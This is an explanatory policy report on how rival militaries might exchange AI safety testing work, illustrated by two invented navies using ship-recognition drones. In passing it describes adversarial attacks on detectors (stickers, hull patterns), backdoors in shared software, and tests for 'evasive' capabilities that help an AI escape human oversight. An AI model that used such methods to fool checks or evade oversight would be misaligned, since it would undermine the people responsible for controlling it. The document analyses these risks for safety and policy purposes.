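# What Rival States Could Share About Military AI Safety, from Principles to Test Data

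## What military AI testing is and how rivals talk about it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in video, steer uncrewed vehicles, sort intelligence and suggest courses of action to commanders. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, says the US military had counted 378 such uses by February 2026. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition. Before a force relies on a system like that, someone has to find out whether it does what it should under the conditions its users expect. This work is usually called test and evaluation, though many sources write TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system matches its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the job.

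Countries normally test their own weapons and keep the results to themselves. But they have a reason to care how well a rival tests its military AI, because a badly tested system can accidentally kill another country's sailors or start a fight that neither government wanted. Officials and researchers have therefore begun to ask whether rivals could share some of their safety work while still competing in everything else.

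### Two navies in one strait

Suppose two rival navies, A and B, patrol the same strait with drones. Each drone carries a camera and a recognition model, which is software that draws a box around every vessel it finds in an image and labels it as, for example, a "fishing boat", "tanker" or "warship". Other software on board uses the label to keep clear of the vessel, follow it or alert a human operator.

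Each navy trained its model on its own images, and neither knows much about the other's model. Navy A fears that B's model will label one of A's supply ships as an attacker, or miss an anchored trawler so that the drone runs into it. Navy B has the same fears about A's model. After a collision at night, with nobody aboard the drone to question, the injured side might well mistake the accident for an attack.

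The case is invented, but drones do run into each other. During a US naval test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second one struck it and vaulted over its deck, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes the crash as apparently the first high-profile accident between two drone vessels. A software glitch is a different fault from the misread ship in the invented case. Both boats were also part of the same American test, so nobody had to wonder whether the collision was deliberate, as somebody would in the strait.

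### From requirements to patrol

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which everyday speech runs together. Testing produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging the data against stated criteria. Someone, usually outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. For example, running the drone's model on ten thousand images is testing, and concluding that it misses too many small boats is evaluation. An official may still decide to field the drone because the fleet needs it by spring.

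Testing starts well before any trial, with writing the requirements, which is harder than it looks. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of engineers who want a robot arm to pick up a tool without hitting anything. They write that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but no arm can do both. Similarly, a naval drone might be required to keep clear of civilian vessels and to inspect suspicious ones, which leaves open what it should do about a suspicious fishing boat. Until someone decides, a tester can't mark the drone's behaviour as right or wrong.

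The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, provides for four sets of data. The model learns from a training set. Developers use a validation set to tune it and a test set, which they share with the testers, to see what the finished model can do. The testers keep a fourth, independent test set to themselves, because developers who have seen test data tend to fit the model to it, even without meaning to. This set shares no images with the other three and includes conditions that the training images lacked.

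Two simple measures do much of the scoring. Say that the independent set shows 200 warships, and that the model applies the label "warship" 190 times and is right in 171 of them. Precision is the share of the model's "warship" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real warships that it labels as such:

precision = 171 / 190 = 0.90

recall = 171 / 200 = 0.855

The 19 wrong labels are other ships that the drone would treat as warships, and the other 29 errors are warships it failed to label. Which kind of error matters more depends on what the drone does next, so an admiral can learn little from a single accuracy figure.

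A model that passes tests on stored images has not yet been tested at sea. Engineers usually integrate it into the larger system in stages, which the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out: a purely digital simulation, then simulation combined with real hardware, then a prototype, then a craft close to the production version. Each stage is more realistic than the last, but also slower and more laborious. If a fault is in the model, the team may have to go back to the data and repeat much of its work.

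Operational trials then examine the whole system, including the people who use it. Under Department of Defense rules, testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it behaves oddly. In other trials, testers attack the system, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. Testing continues after the drone enters service, because conditions drift away from those in the training data (new paint schemes, a different season, a new type of ferry). Somebody has to catch the decline in performance and, if necessary, restore an earlier version of the model. A programme that uses a learned model therefore has to keep paying for a test team, which it could shrink or disband at this point with older kinds of equipment.

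All of this produces a large body of test results, analyses and records, which become assurance evidence when a navy offers them as grounds for believing that a system is safe enough to use. Evidence alone doesn't establish much. Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case as having three parts: claims about what must hold, evidence that bears on the claims, and an argument for why evidence from the tests supports a claim about the system in service. Navy A's claim might be that its drone stays 200 metres away from any small boat in daylight and moderate seas. Its evidence might be 300 trial runs in a sheltered bay. The argument would have to explain why the bay is enough like the strait, and a sceptical reader would question that step most.

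### Why learned software is harder to test

A tester can read the rules programmers write for ordinary software, but a recognition model learns its behaviour from patterns in training images. That behaviour is spread over what may be hundreds of millions of numerical settings, most of which mean nothing to a human reader.

This undermines an assumption that testers of physical machines have long relied on. If they fly an aircraft at two speeds, they can usually estimate how it behaves at the speeds between them. Its behavior can change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, but physics tells engineers where to expect this. The Department of Defense warns that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. A tiny change in an image can produce a completely different label, and these failures may be scattered throughout the range of normal use. Testers can't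 try every input, and even a sensible sample can miss the worst failures. They therefore need to measure typical and worst-case performance separately. To measure worst-case performance, they search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

A model can also fail in unfamiliar conditions because it has learned something other than what its makers intended. A ship detector, for example, may rely on a moving vessel's wake, which is often longer and easier to see than the hull. *Hull First, Wake Second* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of about 10,000 images and scores several detectors by average precision, which combines precision and recall into one number, here on a scale from 0 to 100. One detector, YOLO11-m, scored 57.3 overall but 45.5 on vessels with a weak wake or none, and it raised 109 false alarms on patches of water that only looked like wakes.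 A detector that the researchers designed to rely mainly on the hull scored 61.8 and 54.6, with 62 false alarms, which reduced the gap between the two scores from 11.8 points to 7.2.

A trawler at anchor has no wake. If Navy B tested its model mostly on ships under way, it could report a respectable average and still have a drone that is unusually likely to miss the anchored trawler it might hit. This could happen without anyone being careless. Someone has to think to ask about wakes, because the problem doesn't show up in the average.

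Test results can go out of date whenever a system is updated. The Department of Defense expects some autonomous systems to receive new software weekly or even daily. Retraining a model to recognise a new class of frigate may change how it handles tankers, so testers have to rerun old tests on each version. The problem is harder with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and may keep a memory between tasks. Richard and colleagues point out that evidence about an agent can go out of date even without an update, and they propose giving evidence an expiry date.

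Official procedure does not yet cover these newer systems. *DoD Manual 5000.101* expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) until test methods for them mature. *DoW Issuances*, the official list of manuals under the department's new name, the Department of War, still shows the December 2024 text, unamended. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing" for it. The model on the patrol drone is of an older, better understood kind, so it is a fairly easy case.

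Like fog, an enemy can make recognition difficult, but an enemy can also study the model and adapt. An adversarial input is one altered on purpose so that an AI system gets it wrong. In a well-known demonstration, researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and a traffic-sign classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Some alterations are barely noticeable to people, while others are ordinary disguises that can fool a human lookout too.

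At sea, an attacker can hide a boat from a camera or make it pass for a harmless vessel. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) reports computer tests of printed hull patterns meant to defeat the shore cameras that watch for attacking drone boats. The patterns hid the boat in a minority of attempts and never made it pass for a harmless vessel. Attackers can do that by disguising the boat as a fishing craft, as they have in the Red Sea. Comparing a vessel's appearance with its movement on radar helps, though a patient attacker can move slowly to avoid suspicion. A test set from last year contains none of the tricks an opponent has thought of since, and a navy that publishes the tricks its model failed on gives the opponent a place to start.

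### How rivals talk

States that distrust each other have long had ways of lowering the risk of accidental war. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification or a briefing, meant to reduce misjudgement between states. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looks at how such measures might apply to military AI. It mentions Cold War precedents, including the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, by which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to keep encounters between their ships and aircraft from escalating, without either side giving up any vessels. In the strait, Navy A might tell Navy B which areas its drones patrol without an operator at the controls, or send an officer to explain what a drone does when it loses contact with base. One of CNAS's concerns about AI is that states may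 cut testing short for fear that a rival will field its systems first.

Diplomats sort such conversations by who takes part. Track one means official talks between governments, such as the talks on AI that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. Track two means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who can speak more freely because what they say commits nobody. Track 1.5 brings serving officials together with outside experts. Who takes part affects what can be shared. A retired admiral at a track-two meeting can discuss how a careful navy would test a recognition model, but has no authority to pass on the navy's actual test results.

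Even if the right people meet, it isn't obvious that they should share much. Imbrie and Kania describe a trade-off in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Cooperation on safety can reduce the risk of accidents and miscalculation, but it may also make machine learning more reliable and so let a competitor field military AI faster and more effectively. If state A explains to state B how it stopped its model from missing anchored trawlers, B's drones will hit fewer trawlers, but they will probably also get better at finding A's ships.

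Which parts of this safety work could the two navies exchange? What might the receiving navy learn that the other would regret sharing? Would the exchange lead either navy to test its drones more thoroughly, or to hold back a model that wasn't ready?

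## Six levels of exchange and what can leak at each

A navy could share anything from a one-page policy to an afternoon at the controls of a drone. The six levels group exchanges by what is shared, and they cover most of what officials and researchers have proposed. They are a way to organize the analysis, not an established scale. Higher levels usually bring the rival closer to the working system, but they aren't necessarily more dangerous.

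| Level of exchange | What changes hands | An item from the strait |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principles and policy documents | Statements of what a force intends, requires or forbids | A directive that no drone may approach a "warship" until an operator has confirmed the label |
| 2. Development processes | An account of how the force builds and approves a system: who does what, in what order, and who can stop it | A chart of the steps from collecting images to release, with the officials who sign off on each |
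| 3. Evaluation methods | A procedure for measuring a system, exact enough for others to run on their own | Instructions for scoring a ship detector separately on vessels with a strong wake, a weak one and none |
| 4. Tools | Working software or hardware that does part of the safety work | A program that adds fog and glare to ship images and logs where a detector fails |
| 5. Data | Failure reports and test data | A report that the model missed an anchored trawler at dusk, or the images in the independent test set |
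| 6. Hands-on access | A chance to run, probe or inspect the other side's system | A session in which Navy B's engineers feed their own images to Navy A's model and read the labels |

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, suggests that states could share how they make sure their systems are safe instead of sharing information about the systems. Levels 1 to 3 in this table mostly involve the first kind of information, and levels 5 and 6 involve the second. A tool (level 4) could involve either, depending on what its makers built into it.

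Levels apply to the individual items exchanged, so one forum can cover several levels. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with military and civilian subgroups. Its members would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, which is level 1. They would also notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards, which becomes level 5 once anyone describes what went wrong.

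### Items that straddle two levels

Navy A might publish a standard requiring a recognition model to reach a recall of 0.85 on warships before it goes to sea. That is a requirement, so it belongs with the policy documents even though it contains a number. It doesn't specify which images to test on. If the standard also explains how to assemble the images and count the errors, that part is an evaluation method, and Navy B could run it. If an annex reports what Navy A's current model scored, the annex is data.

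Even a pass mark alone reveals something. A required recall of 0.85 allows at most 30 misses in 200 warships, so B can infer that any model A has fielded did at least that well on A's own test. If B also suspects that A releases its models as soon as they pass, it can guess that the real figure isn't much better. In the earlier example that guess would be right, since the model missed 29. Shoker and colleagues say a state can publish minimum performance standards without divulging intellectual property. They think naming the officials who must approve a system reveals even less.

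A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, so it is both method and data. If A gives B only the rule and B photographs its own ships, the exchange stays at level 3. If A also shares its images, the exchange moves to level 5, because the images reveal details such as how high A's camera sits, how sharp it is and which harbours A has been watching.

Tools raise the same problem, but it is easier to overlook. Software often comes with sample files so that new users can check that it works. If the samples in A's fog program are frames from its patrol cameras, A has handed over data along with the tool, perhaps without anyone noticing. Public photographs would work just as well. Including a sample copy of the detector would be a bigger mistake, because it would give B hands-on access to a version of A's system, which B could run as often as it liked.

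It makes sense to separate such a package into its parts and assign each part its own level, because an officer who clears "a tool" for release may not have checked its sample folder.

### What a rival can gain

Leakage is any unwanted benefit a rival gets from an exchange. It takes three forms. Capability transfer helps the rival build better systems. Capability disclosure shows the rival how good the sharing state's systems are, and vulnerability disclosure shows where they fail.

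One explanation can leak in all three ways. Suppose A fixed the problem with anchored trawlers by training its new drones' detector to look for the hull instead of the wake. If A explains this to B, B's drones get better at finding A's warships at anchor (capability transfer). B also learns that A's new drones can spot a vessel lying still, so B's captains stop trying to hide that way (capability disclosure). And B can work out that A's older drones, which still run the previous model, probably can't (vulnerability disclosure). B's drones will also hit fewer trawlers, but A wanted that, so it doesn't count as leakage.

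Some people value talks for these gains. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports remarks by Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. She argued that AI talks give Washington a view of China's "successes and failures", and asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was a former official speaking at a public event, so her remarks aren't evidence of what US negotiators intend. But Chinese officials can read them too, and can reasonably wonder what US negotiators hope to learn.

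Each level leaks a different mix of information. A policy document transfers almost no capability, but B can learn from A's directive about operators that A's drones will hesitate before approaching a warship. An account of A's development process shows how fast A works and which steps it tends to skip.

Capability transfer becomes a serious concern when states share evaluation methods. The commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the US research organisation RAND, points out that a test of whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks could also help train a system to do so. The wake test carries the same risk because it gives B's engineers a number to improve that they may not have thought of measuring. Sharing a tool also saves B from having to write the software, and the tool's menu of simulated conditions hints at which ones worry A.

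Failure reports and test data mainly reveal vulnerabilities. Hands-on access can leak information in all three ways, and B no longer depends on what A chooses to mention. During a session, B's engineers could search for the model's worst failures just as A's own testers do.

### How this compares with earlier lists of risks

In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest and Williams (2024) ask what Americans and Chinese can discuss in unofficial talks on advanced AI without giving away secrets. One of the two dangers they name is proliferation, the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) capabilities. This is close to capability transfer.

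The second danger is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which information about how capable a country is gets out against its government's wishes. Guest and Williams write that a rival could then work around a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces.

Known weaknesses need their own category because a government would weigh their disclosure differently. A navy might choose to advertise how good its drones are, and Guest and Williams note historical cases in which deliberate disclosure of strategic capabilities had a stabilising effect. But a navy seems very unlikely to reveal that its drones can't detect a ship at anchor.

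*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks. Cooperation might advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, advance a rival relative to oneself, expose sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to cause harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden way in) in jointly built software.

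The first two risks both involve capability transfer, but a state may view them very differently. If the hull-first fix improves both fleets equally, A keeps any lead it had, although ships on both sides become harder to hide. If only B needed the fix, A's lead shrinks.

The risk of exposing sensitive information includes both kinds of disclosure and extends to secrets about technology other than AI. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a joint study of how AI might threaten a country's digital infrastructure, which could require that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival. A set of maritime test images might show the layout of a naval base in the background.

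Openings for harm are a separate risk from leakage because they hurt the side that receives something, rather than the side that shares it. If A installs B's fog program on its test computers, a backdoor in the program could harm A even though A has told B nothing.

### Four research areas, rated

Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of AI safety research against these risks. Verification, a broader term here than it is for testers, means ways of certifying claims about an AI system or the hardware behind it, such as how much computing power was used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means the shared computers and software that researchers use. Evaluations measure what a system can do and how safe it is.

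| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival relative to oneself | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

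These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and none of them is higher than moderate.

The argument is that protocols and verification do little to advance the global frontier, because people who write a protocol are recording what they already know, and verification mostly confirms claims about a system without improving it. Infrastructure such as software for safety experiments can also speed up other experiments, though it probably adds little to what researchers already have. Evaluations don't improve a system directly, but developers may treat a hard benchmark as a target.

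Verification is unlikely to help a rival pull ahead if the partners check only properties that everyone knows about in advance. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols can also stick to common knowledge. Evaluations are riskier, because evaluators try to draw out the best performance a system can give, and the techniques for doing so are useful to anyone. For instance, telling a language model to "think step by step" helps an evaluator find its upper limit, but also makes it better at many tasks. Shared infrastructure could help a rival too, but the other partners would be more likely to notice.

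Evaluations are also more likely to expose sensitive information, since testing a model's skill at cyberattacks or weapons design takes specialist knowledge that the partners would have to pool. Partners who build shared infrastructure on top of national systems may have to describe those systems, although general testing software such as Britain's Inspect probably avoids the problem. Verification is a mixed case, because an inspector counting the chips in a data centre may also see how its owners guard it.

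A partner could do harm by diverting a shared computing cluster to its own ends or slipping a backdoor into common software. A backdoor in a verification system could let a rival fake compliance, but developing the system in the open, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make that harder. Joint work on a benchmark offers few openings for harm, while a joint test offers more if the rival gets access to the model. Protocols involve no contact with a system. States sometimes steer standards towards their own interests, but Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk as minimal.

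They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas, but that this is no reason to avoid the other two. However, they rate subjects of research, so a single rating can cover several levels of exchange. "Evaluations" includes both agreeing on a scoring rule (level 3) and letting a rival test a model (level 6), so a government would learn little about either from that one rating.

Two limits matter more for the navies. Bucknall and colleagues don't assess what cooperation in each area would achieve, and they consider AI safety research in general, not military systems. Protocols get their low rating partly because partners can leave out anything that touches national security. Two navies discussing how to test a warship detector can't do that, because the sensitive part is the subject of the talks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make a similar exception in *The 2026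 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, where they take up the idea that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. So the ratings are a useful first guess about which kinds of work leak less, but they are probably too low for the navies.

A small poll gives some idea of the benefits. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from track-two talks or AI safety work to score twelve topics for official US–China talks on their value in reducing serious risks and the chance of real progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of real progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found all thirteen people through contacts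 and their referrals, and the poll covered topics, not how deep an exchange should go. It can't show whether sharing a test method would lead a navy to make fewer safety cuts, meaning decisions to shorten, skip or weaken testing or safeguards to field a system sooner or more cheaply.

### Working in parallel or together

Rivals can also cooperate without handing over much. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, and collaboration, in which they pursue the goals jointly. They class the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common intentions on AI, as coordination. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested a model together.

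If A and B each promise to score their detectors separately on ships without a wake, and each does so at home, they are coordinating at level 3 and have exchanged only the text of the method. If they run the test together on the same images, they are collaborating, and have probably exchanged data as well. The distinction only partly follows the six levels, because two navies could draft a glossary together, which is collaboration at level 1. At level 6, though, some collaboration is hard to avoid, because the host has to admit visitors.

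Bucknall and colleagues think protocols suit coordination between governments, especially if the wording specifies what to achieve and not how. B learns less from a rule that drones must keep 200 metres away from small boats than from a description of how A's drones do so.

### Topics that carry less risk

Guest and Williams go further than general categories and list topics that people could discuss in track-two talks with a low risk of either danger. Most of them concern governance:

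- how AI developers carry out practices such as risk assessment before release, outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), what new practices they might adopt, and what overall frameworks they use
- what countries have learned from regulating AI, and which risks each can handle alone
- which risks need international action, what institutions or agreements would help, and which "red lines" nobody should cross
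- how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries while still sharing its benefits, for instance through norms on what researchers publish

The rest are more technical. People could discuss how catastrophic accidents or misuse might happen, and what recent safety research implies. They could also share safety techniques that do little to make a system more capable. The brief lists three: keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another, discouraging them from seeking power, and detecting anomalies, such as an input very unlike the training data. Safe interaction and anomaly detection would be useful in the strait, where A's drones will meet B's and either side's drones may meet a vessel unlike any in their training data.

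Evaluations are only partly on the list. Guest and Williams are fairly comfortable with discussing how to govern them, and with sharing technical details of tests for "evasive" capabilities, which would help an AI system escape human oversight. They are much warier of sharing tests for offensive capabilities, because evaluators often push a system to show the capability being tested, and a rival could use the same methods to acquire it. A test of how well a drone finds warships looks closer to the offensive kind.

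All these topics are low-risk only if people leave out non-public details, and even then a bare fact can be revealing. Guest and Williams note that if a company says it has begun red teaming for a particular dangerous skill, listeners may conclude that its models could now have that skill. Likewise, if A mentions that it has started testing its detector against printed hull patterns, B may guess that A has met such patterns at sea or plans to let its drones act on their own labels. B may act on that guess even if it is wrong.

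### Why the level doesn't settle the risk

Suppose Navy A is deciding which of two things to share. The first is a set of 2,000 images of merchant ships, taken by a harbour camera that A scrapped ten years ago. The second is a current account of how A retests its detector. A sends a new version to sea every week but runs the full set of tests against disguised vessels only on every fourth version. The account is riskier to share, even though it describes a process (level 2) and the images are data (level 5). B could learn almost nothing from the images that it couldn't learn from a public webcam. But B would learn from the account that A's drones may carry a version without full testing for three weeks out of four, and that this is the time to try a disguise.

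The two differ partly in how specific they are. "We retest after updates" and "we run the full tests on every fourth version" describe the same process, but only the second is useful to an attacker. Guest and Williams similarly point out that a company's detailed explanation of how it audits its models could expose facts about their design or training data.

Older data is usually safer to share, because cameras and models change. Age helps less if the current model is a retrained version of the old one and still has some of its blind spots, or if the images show warships, which stay in service for decades. Information that is already public is safer still. Shoker and colleagues consider it comparatively low-risk to share datasets of public but hard-to-find information, though they expect the risk to grow if future AI models begin to make dangerous discoveries.

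Sensitivity also depends on which system the item concerns. Test results for software that steers around buoys are less sensitive than results for software that picks out targets, even in the same format and from the same test range. But helping with the less sensitive software still carries risk. RAND warns that sharing safety measures ("seatbelts and brakes") may make a rival confident enough to use AI in military roles for which it isn't yet reliable enough. RAND considers non-technical topics, such as risk management and incident reporting, less risky on the whole, though some of them could have the same effect.

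The last factor is the recipient's own skill. If B's engineers are about as good as A's, they will probably think of the wake test themselves before long, so A gives up little by describing it. RAND acknowledges this argument about Chinese researchers but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. A skilled team can also learn more from a raw failure report, because it knows what kind of model tends to fail like that and what else would probably fool it.

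## How an exchange could reduce cuts to safety

A navy would accept leakage only in the hope of having fewer accidents. An exchange can reduce accidents only if it leads someone to test more thoroughly, and whether it can do that depends on why militaries cut tests.

### Why competition shortens testing

In the 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave an early account of how rivalry can lead militaries to cut safety testing. A military can adopt a new technology too slowly and fall behind, or too quickly and field an immature system. If it believes a rival is hurrying, it worries more about falling behind and shortens its tests. The rival notices and does the same. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety and distinguish it from an arms race. The fear can also be self-fulfilling, since it can lead both sides to cut tests even if neither had planned to.

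They expect the pressure to cut safety to peak just before and during wars. In the Second World War, for instance, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. But they also point out that militaries want weapons that work, and that officials have strong bureaucratic reasons to make sure they do.

The US military now openly puts speed first. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", where alignment roughly means that a system does what people intend. Officials must remove "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and a new monthly board can waive any requirement not set by law. New commercial models are supposed to reach users within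 30 days of public release. Leaders of the main projects report monthly on how fast they deploy, but the unclassified text requires no comparable figure on testing.

A presidential memorandum in June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the memorandum named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. They also think compressing evaluation into 30 days defeats the purpose of hurrying, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it.

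Meanwhile the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. According to Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field. Staff told GAO they feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid some tests. These figures cover weapons of all kinds, and they measure only oversight, since the services still run their own tests.

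Evidence specific to AI is thinner. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four said that no requirements for that use matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three weren't sure that anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

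Competition is only part of the reason for these cuts. The AI strategy cites the race as the reason to hurry, but the order that shrank the testing office directed it to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. Talks with China might reduce the pressure to hurry, but they would not address the motive for shrinking the office.

Outsiders know less about Chinese testing. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related work that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests rapid prototyping but doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) describes Chinese experts' own concerns about weak military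 standards and testing, and about using untrustworthy AI in war.

Chinese leaders say publicly that they want both speed and testing. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the military's newspaper warned in June 2026 of a "severe threat" from AI models that distort facts to suit their users. *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping called the next month for an "intelligent military system" and "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". American planners can't learn from either statement how long the Chinese navy tests a drone.

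### Four early proposals

CNAS proposed four ways to ease the pressure on testing. The first is public signalling, a level 1 measure in which defence leaders stress that military AI needs strong testing. It requires little effort. Horowitz and Scharre argue that emphasising tests need not discourage experiments, because experiments are how a military finds its accident risks. They worry more that a state's private actions will not match its public statements.

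Second, states could publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do (level 2). The United States already takes a similar approach to legal reviews of weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them but not sharing its own. The drawback is that rivals that learn to test well will field better weapons.

The third proposal, international test standards, would combine levels 1 and 3. Nobody could enforce or verify the standards, but they would give willing states something to agree on. The standards have the same drawback.

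The last proposal is to share civilian research on AI safety, modeled on the US–Soviet Apollo-Soyuz space mission of 1975. Civilian findings can end up in weapons, so states would have to choose the subjects carefully.

None of the four requires a military to share test data or give a rival access to a working system. Each government still has to make the hard judgement of whether it is more afraid that a rival's weapons will work or that they will go wrong.

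### Assistance

The most direct way to reduce a rival's safety cuts is to give it something that makes testing better or cheaper. This assistance works only if Navy B is skipping a test because it lacks skill, staff or money, not because it doesn't care about the result. Whatever Navy A shares has to fill that gap. Navy B must then put some of the savings into more testing and act on what the tests find.

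The Chinese experts' worries suggest that the first premise holds for at least part of the Chinese military. It looks weaker for the United States. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds with digital models of a weapon. The Pentagon could do this without foreign help, and it should save time without dropping tests.

Evaluation methods, tools and data (levels 3 to 5) are best for assistance, because B's engineers can use them directly. Hands-on access also works if the visiting engineers tell their hosts what they found. An account of A's development process might show B a step worth copying, such as withholding one test set from the developers. A statement of principles gives a test team almost nothing it can use.

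B may use the time it saves to field its weapons sooner rather than test them more thoroughly. Suppose a full set of tests takes B twelve weeks but its admirals allow eight, so B runs two thirds of them. A then gives B a simulator that doubles the speed of testing. B could now run every test in six weeks and still field its drone two weeks earlier than before, which would suit both navies. But if the admirals cut the allowance to four weeks, B will again skip a third of the tests, and A will face the same drone four weeks sooner. B will test more than it did before if the admirals allow more than four weeks, so A doesn't need B to spend all the saved time on testing.

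B may also use a better drone more often, so RAND's warning about seatbelts and brakes applies here. If the chance of an accident on each patrol halves but B triples its patrols, accidents rise by half.

### Reassurance

An exchange could also change what the navies believe about each other. Reassurance means that each side learns that the other is not skipping tests, and so feels less need to skip its own. It rests on four premises:

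1. Navy A cuts tests partly because it expects B to cut them.
2. B actually tests more than A thinks.
3. B can show this in a way that A believes.
4. A would rather test fully alongside B than get ahead while B is still testing.

The last premise is easy to overlook. Suppose A values the possible outcomes as follows, on an invented scale where higher is better:

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
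|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| A cuts tests | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B testing fully. Testing fully is worth 4p to A, and cutting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Testing fully is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. A navy that sees a 50 percent chance of the other side testing fully will therefore cut, even though it would prefer that both sides test fully.

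Now suppose getting ahead alone is worth 5 to A instead of 3. Cutting is then worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible p. No evidence about B would give A a reason to test, and an honest report that B is taking the time to test would only confirm that A could get ahead by cutting.

If A is the first kind of navy, B still has to convince it. A statement that B tests fully won't do, because a navy that had cut its tests would say the same. A began at 50 percent and should stay there. Suppose instead that A's officers may choose 20 of B's trial runs on the day and watch the raw recordings. If a navy that tests fully could meet this request 90 percent of the time, and one that doesn't could fake its way through 20 percent of the time, then A's estimate after a successful visit should be:

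(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

That is above two thirds, so A tests. The visit changes A's mind only because a cheat would probably have failed.

Data and hands-on access (levels 5 and 6) are therefore the strongest forms of reassurance, and a bare statement of principles is the weakest. A description of a development process falls in between if the process leaves evidence that outsiders can check, such as a new test range or a larger staff. CNAS likewise expects public statements to be more credible when accompanied by major investment in testing. Some technical methods could also let a state prove a claim about its test results without revealing the results.

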